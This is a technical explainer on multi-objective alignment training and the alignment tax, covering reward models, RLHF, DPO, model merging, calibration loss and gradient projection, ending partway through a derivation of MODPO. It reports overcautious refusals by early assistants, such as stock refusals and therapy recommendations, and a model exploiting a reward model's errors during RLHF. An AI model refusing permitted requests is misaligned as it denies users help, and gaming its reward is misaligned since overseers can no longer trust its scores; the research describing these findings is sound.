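# Modular alignment methods and the alignment tax

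## How models are trained on several objectives

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Its developers then use alignment training to make its answers suit the people who use it. This training usually has several aims, called *objectives*, such as making answers helpful, harmless and true. Objectives can conflict, and a gain on one that comes with a loss on another is a *trade-off*. A trade-off differs from the *alignment tax*, which is the loss of general ability or reliability that alignment training causes. Joint methods train one model on all the objectives together, while modular methods train a separate component for each objective and then combine them.

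A single prompt can show how helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow instructions about how much weight to give each objective, then asked it, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, geese and turkeys, then elk, moose and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added a reminder about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." That refusal seems harmless, but it doesn't help a licensed hunter.

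### Preference data and reward models

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so most alignment training starts from comparisons. Each record holds a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that a person preferred, and the answer $y_l$ that the person rejected. Developers who train for more than one objective need several sets of these judgements. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank the same answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and collected 361,903 compared pairs for each. The two rankings can conflict. In the paper's example, a detailed, accurate answer to a question about making methamphetamine ranks high on helpfulness but is extremely harmful. The judgements are also noisy. Annotators agreed with one another on 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons, compared with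 the 50% expected by chance.

To turn comparisons into something a training algorithm can maximise, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

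$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal rewards, people choose each one half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these percentages.

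A *reward model* is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In symbols, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data.

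Researchers can also use reward models to measure how far two objectives conflict. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. The result would have been close to chance if the two judgements were unrelated, so the much lower score means that features which earned a high mark on one objective tended to earn a low mark on the other.

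### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

With a reward model in hand, developers can run reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The loop repeats over many thousands of prompts. The standard objective has two terms:

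$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, the model as it was before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities under $\pi$ have moved from those under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is zero when they match. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

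*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a restraint the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Bai and colleagues observed the first problem. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against the first model while checking progress with the second. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, a sign that the language model was exploiting the first model's errors. It is less clear how much the penalty helps. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary, while Lee and colleagues used 0.2.

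The best possible solution to this problem has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of that product over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

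To prove this for one prompt, we can rewrite maximising the two-term objective as minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving $r/\beta$ inside the logarithm gives $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta))\big)$. Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$, and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ to compensate, turns the average into $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is maximised when the divergence reaches its minimum of zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

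Suppose the reference model refuses 80% of the time and gives a useful answer 20% of the time, and the reward is 0 for a refusal and 1 for a useful answer. The best model gives the useful answer about 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and almost 100% at $\beta = 0.1$. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model has zero probability under the best model too, whatever its reward.

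### Direct preference optimisation

Developers cannot use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this, which they named direct preference optimisation (DPO). They took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models, with no reward model in it. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

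$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, training could cause the model to degenerate.

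DPO removes the separate reward model and the need to generate answers during training, so it takes much less compute than RLHF and is much simpler. The two methods are exactly equivalent only in theory, because the equivalence requires that Bradley–Terry describes people's choices and that the model can represent any set of probabilities. Usefully for modular methods, any model trained with DPO is also a reward model, since $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ scores an answer up to a constant that depends on the prompt.

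### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Everything so far has used one reward. With several, the common approach is to add them up:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

The list $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ is the *weighting*. Its entries are nonnegative and sum to one. The combined reward can replace $r$ in the RLHF objective and in the closed-form optimum without any other change.

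An objective's weight doesn't by itself show how much it influences training. If one reward model's scores range from −10 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, the first will dominate the combined score when the weights are equal. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) also point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that doubling the weight on an objective will not in general double the result on it.

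To compare models without fixing a weighting in advance, researchers look at the scores on each objective side by side. Here are four made-up models, with weightings in the order helpfulness, harmlessness:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
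| D | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C dominates D, so there is no reason to choose D. No model in the table dominates A, B or C, so those three make up the *Pareto front*, the set of models or settings where no objective can improve without another getting worse. In real experiments nobody knows the true front, so researchers plot the best points their training procedure reached and call that the front.

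C is on the front, but no weighting selects it. A and B tie when helpfulness counts for about 46%, with a weighted sum of about 5.2 each. At every other weighting, one of them scores higher than that, while C never scores above 4. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case, in which maximising a fixed weighted sum finds points where the front bulges outwards and misses those where it bends inwards.

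Hayes and colleagues note that choosing between models at random is a partial remedy. A coin flip between A and B averages 5.5 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness, which beats C on both. However, half the users would get a model that scores 2 on harmlessness. They make a similar point about medicine, where patients would probably object to a treatment chosen at random.

*Hypervolume* summarizes a whole front in one number. Each model defines a box between its scores and a shared reference point, which must be no better than any of the models on any objective. The hypervolume is the total region these boxes cover, counting overlaps once. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the front in the table covers an area of 34. D adds nothing because its box lies inside C's, and removing C would lower the area to 30. A larger hypervolume normally means a better front, although a few papers measure the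 area on the other side of the curve, where smaller is better.

The reference point strongly affects the hypervolume. Measured from (2, 2), the same front has a hypervolume of 4, and only C contributes to it. Lee and colleagues set their reference point slightly below the worst score that any method they compared reached on each objective, so adding a poor method could change every method's hypervolume. It is therefore useful to compare hypervolumes within one experiment, but comparisons across papers mean very little.

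### Three forms of joint training

The most direct way to train on several objectives is *multi-objective RLHF* (MORLHF), which fixes a weighting, runs reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards, and repeats the process for each new weighting. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the result as a front of language models from which a user can later pick. Each model is trained for the exact trade-off it will be used for, so researchers often treat MORLHF as the standard for methods that use less compute to match.

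The drawback is the compute needed for training. Lee and colleagues trained eleven models to vary the weights on two objectives in steps of 0.1, which took 101.94 GPU hours on an A100. The same spacing needs 66 runs for three objectives and 286 for four. Coarser spacing takes fewer runs, but Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, warn that a small change in preferences can require a very different model.

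*Mixed-data training* combines the data for all the objectives and trains once. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together. These models learned both objectives, although models trained on only one had failed badly on the other's data. Larger reward models did better on both objectives at once and depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data.

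The reinforcement learning that followed went less well. Early versions of their assistant gave exaggerated replies to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team thinks this happened because a stock refusal probably scores very well on harmlessness and only requires the model to recognise a harmful request, whereas being helpful takes much more learning. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

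In mixed-data training, the proportions of the data implicitly weight the objectives, and changing the proportions requires another training run. Zhou and colleagues tested a version with explicit weights, which multiplies the DPO loss on each dataset by that objective's weight, but it still produces a separate model for each weighting.

A *conditioned model* takes the weighting as an input, so a single model can serve many trade-offs. Lee and colleagues put the weighting in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, they varied the numbers and rewarded the model according to the weighting in the prompt. Their run took 8.95 GPU hours, less than a tenth of the MORLHF total. However, one set of parameters has to handle every trade-off, and someone has to choose which weightings to train it on.

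### What makes a method modular

A method is modular to the extent that developers can train, replace or drop the component for one objective without retraining the components for the others. MORLHF is partly modular because it uses a separate reward model for each objective, so developers can improve the harmlessness model without changing the helpfulness model. But the language model is trained on all the objectives together and needs retraining after any such change. It therefore helps to identify which parts of a system are separate.

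Some methods keep the objectives separate only in their reward models. MORLHF does this, as does MODPO, a multi-objective extension of DPO. MODPO reuses the same reward models for every weighting of the objectives.

Developers can also separate the objectives in the language model's parameters, by training a *specialist* for each objective and then combining the specialists. *Merging* makes one model by averaging or adding their parameters. With a weighting $\mathbf{w}$ and specialists $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, the simplest merged model is $w_1\theta_1 + \dots + w_n\theta_n$. The specialists must share an architecture and a starting point. Changing the weighting then takes some arithmetic instead of a training run, but the merged model has not been trained for the new weighting, so developers have to test whether it performs well.

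A specialist can be an *adapter* instead of a whole model. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that developers train while the main model stays frozen. The usual kind is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, and uses $W_0 + BA$ in place of $W_0$. If $d$ and $k$ are both 12,288 and $r$ is 4, LoRA trains about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

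Hu and colleagues could add the product of an adapter's two small matrices to the main weights so that it did not slow the model down, and subtract it later to switch to another adapter. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the file for one fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions sharing one base model would fit in about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for full copies. Keeping a separate adapter for each objective therefore takes very little extra storage.

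Another option combines the specialists' predictions and leaves their parameters unchanged. At each step, every specialist gives its probabilities for the next token, and a rule mixes them according to the weighting. The specialists must share a vocabulary. All of them must also run for every token, so the method saves compute during training but uses more when generating text.

Finally, developers can use the specialists as teachers. They train each specialist separately, then train a single student model to imitate each one in its own domain. The student takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size, but it needs another round of training, which again combines the objectives in one set of parameters.

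## The alignment tax and how large it is

"Alignment tax" usually means the general ability that a model loses when developers train it to be helpful or safe, which can appear as lower scores on tasks such as mathematics or translation. Some authors use the term when strengthening one of a model's values shifts others. It can also include extra work for the developer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes a "safety tax" that covers both how hard a technique is to implement and how much ability the model loses.

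Here, the alignment tax is always a loss of general ability or reliability, never a trade-off between objectives or the compute that training takes.

### Measuring the tax

Researchers test the model before and after alignment training and subtract:

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

$S$ is the score on one benchmark or the average over several. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) both use this definition. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly before training and 66% afterwards has an alignment tax of 4 points. If its score rises, the tax is negative.

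The measured tax depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured what a model that already followed instructions lost during RLHF. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared released chat models with the pretrained models they came from, so its figures cover all the training in between. Sun and Kim's teams gave released chat models another round of alignment training, so the starting scores already include any tax from the first round.

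The size of the alignment tax also depends on the benchmarks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored two to three points lower on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, after its chat training. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as "write at least 400 words", rose from 19.4% to 77.1%. Averaging the two changes would give a large negative tax, meaning a net gain.

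### Early reports

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic aligned models with a prompt and, according to Lin and colleagues' summary, saw no significant tax. A prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so this result is weak evidence about the tax from training.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports an alignment tax in InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Training with RLHF lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks. To counter this, OpenAI mixed pretraining data into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept training on ordinary text prediction while learning to score higher on the reward model. Sun and colleagues note that this kind of mixing can reduce the tax, but takes more compute and adds another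 proportion for developers to tune.

In their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues found that the tax depended on model size. Their smaller models got worse on many tests after RLHF, while their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. Most later measurements use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they may overstate the tax for the much larger models that companies deploy.

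### How much the loss varies

Two studies from 2026 trained the same two open models for safety and found very different losses in capability. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, by Cai, Wen and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. The average score on four tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by 29.3 points for Llama and 27.0 for Qwen. Kim and colleagues instead used DPO on human comparisons for harmlessness, and tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Llama lost 5.4 points and Qwen 1.5.

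The averages hide a lot of variation between tests. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's score fell only from 68.6% to 67.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but from 91.0% to 24.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured this unevenness in a more controlled experiment. Yuan trained adapters on 8 of the 32 layers of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, using a version of DPO that corrects for answer length and keeps the preferred answers probable. The training data were 549 synthetic comparisons about company filings. In most of them, a long analytical answer was preferred to a shortened one with the figures removed, and in the rest, the right software tool was preferred to a wrong one. Yuan repeated the training eight times and tested each model on 160 questions per task.

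| Task | Required output | Before | After | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date, as structured data | 97.50% | 96.95% | 0.55 |
| Tool call | A tool's name and its inputs, as structured data | 98.75% | 95.23% | 3.52 |
| Routing | One of five fixed labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | 30.16 |

Yuan had decided in advance to call an ability preserved only if statistical tests placed the change within five points in either direction. Extraction met this standard and tool calling narrowly missed it. Routing got much worse in all eight runs, with losses from 16.9 to 45.0 points. The experiment shows that one training run can preserve one skill and badly damage another. But it used one small model, synthetic preferences and three narrow tasks, and none of the training concerned safety, so the 30-point loss isn't an estimate for chat assistants in general.

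Poor scoring can also make a tax appear where there is none. Partway through training, the model scored 61.6% on the extraction task under exact text matching. Most of the apparent errors were answers such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan counted these as correct, the score rose to 98.8%.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues compared ways of reducing the tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They first taught it to follow instructions, then ran a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained the model on the chosen answers. During RLHF, they tested the model on common sense, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common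 sense improved at first and then declined.

The remedies included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, penalising changes to the predictions, and training with LoRA. Each of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. The best results came from a method that needs no further training. If $\theta_0$ holds the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ the weights after it, the averaged model is

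$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This is the same arithmetic as merging specialists, except that it combines a model with its own earlier version. Varying $\alpha$ produced a better front between reward and retained ability than nearly every other remedy, including a stronger KL penalty in PPO.

Lin and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining data, using up to four times as much of it as alignment data. This beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They suspect the sample was too small to cover every ability, since the model was pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens.

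Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two tasks to explain why averaging works. Averaging helps most when the tasks are similar but the two networks have learned to rely on different features, because the combined network can use both sets. In a language model, the early layers do basic work such as representing words, which is needed for both chatting and translating. Averaging should therefore help most in those layers. Lin and colleagues tested this by splitting the language model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

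Their layer-by-layer method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), gives each block $k$ its own proportion:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}^{[k]} = (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]} + \alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}$$

The developer chooses an overall $\alpha$, and the block proportions must average to it. The RLHF model then writes answers to the training prompts, and the method keeps about 2,000 that score highly. It then adjusts the proportions to maximize the probability that the averaged model gives those answers. With three blocks, the method adjusts only three numbers, which limits overfitting. Six or nine blocks gave slightly worse results than three, but still better results than using one proportion throughout.

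On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO, HMA raised the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32%. These gains are modest, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some tax remains. They recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they report reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this gives the RLHF model only a fifth of the weight, which is surprisingly little given that the averaged model is supposed to keep all the benefits of RLHF.

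### Loss of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

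Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A model that is always 90% confident and right 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5.

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration in seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU-Pro, chat training changed accuracy by at most about three points in either direction, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose in every model, from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. The models became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would miss most of this damage.

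They then averaged each chat model with its pretrained version. Their main method moves along an arc between the two sets of weights, though averaging along a straight line gave similar results. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 3 12B, where $\lambda$ is the chat model's share. The last column is a safety score from ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, where higher is safer.

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen safety |
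|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At $\lambda = 0.4$, the averaged model is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the chat model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues emphasise such "sweet spots" and report larger accuracy gains in bigger models. But the same model follows instructions only about half as well as the chat model, and its safety score is back at the pretrained level. Even at $\lambda = 0.9$, averaging loses 28 of the 43 points of safety that chat training added. Averaging also removed the safety gains in Qwen2.5-7B. Its chat version scored 82.8 on ToxiGen, but every averaged version scored below 60, slightly worse than the pretrained model.

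This makes averaging look less attractive than it did in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. One likely reason is that the earlier model in those experiments already followed instructions, whereas Hu and colleagues mixed in a raw pretrained model. Lin and colleagues also judged alignment by reward and win rate, which may not reveal a loss of safety.

### Shifts in other values

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) studies how strengthening or suppressing one of a model's values affects the others. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include security, power and hedonism. The dataset has 29,568 combinations of a scenario, a value and an action. The model rates each action on a five-point scale before and after the intervention, and the paper converts these ratings into a score for each value.

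The average change in the target value is the gain. To find side effects, Chen and Shen look at how the changes in each pair of values move together across scenarios. If scenarios that raise the model's score for security also tend to lower its score for stimulation, the two changes are correlated. They collect these correlations in a matrix $R$ and summarise it as

$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

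where $\lVert R \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A low number means that the values changed mostly independently.

Chen and Shen steered four models by putting examples in the prompt, and also fine-tuned one of them, Qwen3-4B. In the prompting tests, the gain in the target value ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, while nVAT, their measure of coupling between values, stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. The formula can only give numbers this low if it leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself. Chen and Shen stress that similar gains can come with different amounts of coupling, but the differences were small, given standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. nVAT also counts any coordinated change toward the tax, even a welcome one. It can detect side effects that a test of the target value would miss, but it doesn't measure lost ability.

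### What causes the tax

The most common explanation for the alignment tax is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data changes parameters that the network needed for older skills. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that losses grew as RLHF went on, as well as a control experiment by Kim and colleagues. When they trained Llama on a random 5% of the harmlessness comparisons instead of all of them, the tax fell from 5.42 points to 1.08. The model's accuracy at ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one still rose by 7.0 points, compared with 8.7 for the full dataset.

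Forgetting doesn't explain why some updates do more harm than others. One proposal is that the gradients conflict. A gradient $g$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Suppose $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of the safety loss and $g_{\text{gen}}$ is the gradient of the loss on some general task. A safety step of size $\eta$ changes the general loss by approximately

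$$-\eta\; g_{\text{gen}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the general loss goes up.

Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the overlap. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, scales the general gradient to length one, calls it $u$, and replaces the safety gradient with

$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - (u \cdot g_{\text{safe}})\,u$$

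The new gradient is perpendicular to $u$, so a small step along it leaves the general loss almost unchanged. With several general tasks, the method makes their gradients perpendicular to one another and subtracts the overlap with each. It removes both helpful and harmful overlap. The directions shift as the model learns, so the method recalculates them every few steps.

In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues protected two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and estimated each from about 200 examples. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on safety data. AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, while StrongReject and WildChat test safety. The last column shows results for an average of the models before and after DPO.

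| Test | Before | DPO | DPO with projection | DPO with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.07 | 66.21 | 71.57 | 70.36 |
| IFEval | 67.28 | 41.22 | 63.77 | 63.36 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.30 | 33.17 | 49.59 | 45.40 |
| StrongReject (safety) | 56.59 | 97.66 | 85.89 | 73.22 |
| WildChat (safety) | 15.80 | 42.80 | 38.40 | 30.80 |

Projection recovered most or all of the lost ability on these three general tests. It reduced safety somewhat, but much less than averaging did. It also took less time than mixing in general data. In a comparison using supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, plain training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing 4 hours 5 minutes.

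Sun and colleagues' headline figure is less convincing. They average the percentage change on ten tests, which gives a lot of weight to tests with very low scores. For Llama trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, projection raised this average from 19.74% to 32.98%. The improvement on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accounts for more than all of that increase, though the model's score there rose only from 0.28% to 3.28% correct.

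Better evidence for the gradient explanation comes from changing which direction the method protects. Qwen2.5-7B answered 3.33% of SimpleQA questions correctly before safety training and 1.57% after ordinary DPO. It scored 1.94% when only the helpfulness direction was protected and 3.17% when only the truthfulness direction was. The benefit on this test disappeared when the researchers never recalculated the directions. The numbers are small, but we'd expect this pattern if conflicting gradients cause part of the tax. Sun and colleagues don't claim they cause all of it.

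Cai and colleagues looked for the conflict in particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. They gave each head a conflict score based on both how far its safety and general gradients disagree and how much general ability depends on it. They then fine-tuned only a quarter of the heads at a time. On Qwen, general ability fell by 22.1 points when they trained the heads with the highest scores and by 3.6 when they trained those with the lowest. On Llama, the drops were 10.1 and 4.8 points. Training a random quarter of Llama's heads lowered general ability by 8.3 points, compared with 29.3 for training all of them, so most of the reduction in the tax on that model came simply from training fewer heads.

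A third possible cause is a mismatch in format. Yuan suggests that preference data full of long, analytical answers may do the most damage to tasks whose outputs look least like them. The routing task, which requires a single label, got worse by the most. At the worst point in training, 19.6% of its outputs failed the format check, often because the model had invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, this had fallen to 10.6%, while another 25.8% of outputs were valid labels but the wrong ones. Format failures therefore account for less than a third of the final errors. Three tasks are too few to confirm or rule out this cause, and the extraction questions shared many companies and filing sections with the training data, which may have protected that skill.

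Test format might also help explain the uneven losses in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Their knowledge tests only required the model to pick an answer, while the mathematics tests required it to write out a solution. Safety training could have disrupted the model's ability to write out solutions more than its underlying knowledge. However, mathematics also requires longer reasoning, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

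### When the tax is near zero or negative

Bai and colleagues showed early on, with their larger models, that alignment training doesn't have to reduce ability. Three of the seven models that Hu and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro also became more accurate after chat training. The largest gain was 3.0 points, for Gemma 3 1B. But a model can have a negative tax on accuracy and still become much less reliable. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.9 points of accuracy while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.64.

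Choosing the training data carefully can bring the tax close to zero. Kim and colleagues found that the most damaging comparisons were often those on which the starting model already strongly favoured one answer. The model either has little left to learn from such a comparison, because it favours the right answer, or has to change a lot, because it favours the wrong one. They split a preference dataset into fifths by this measure. Training Llama on the riskiest fifth lowered its general ability by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 for the safest fifth.

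Their full method also avoids pairs of very different lengths and pairs whose vocabulary resembles that of general tasks. Using the best 5% of the harmlessness comparisons, it reduced the tax from 5.42 points to 0.93 for Llama and from 1.49 to 0.13 for Qwen. A random 5% did almost as well for Llama, with a tax of 1.08 points. The benefit was clearer in alignment, where accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 with random selection and 8.7 with all the data.

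Developers can also start alignment during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* describes adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to the data, so that the model learns it alongside its general skills. The effect on general ability was marginal.

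## MODPO: folding other objectives into one preference loss

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) requires a full reinforcement learning run for every weighting of the objectives. Zhou and colleagues developed multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) to avoid reinforcement learning. Like DPO, MODPO trains a language model directly on human comparisons. It needs comparisons for only one objective and uses reward models to correct them for the others. In theory, it produces the same models as MORLHF. In experiments, it usually matched or beat MORLHF with less than a third of the compute.

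### Deriving the loss

Take two objectives, helpfulness with reward $r_1$ and weight $w_1$, and harmlessness with reward $r_2$ and weight $w_2$. The developer has a dataset of helpfulness comparisons and a reward model for harmlessness, and wants the model $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ that is best for the weighted sum of the two rewards. The closed-form optimum links that model to the sum:

$$w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

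The comparisons only say something about helpfulness, so the next step is to solve for $r_1$:

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_1} \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\, r_2(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{w_1} \log Z(x)$$

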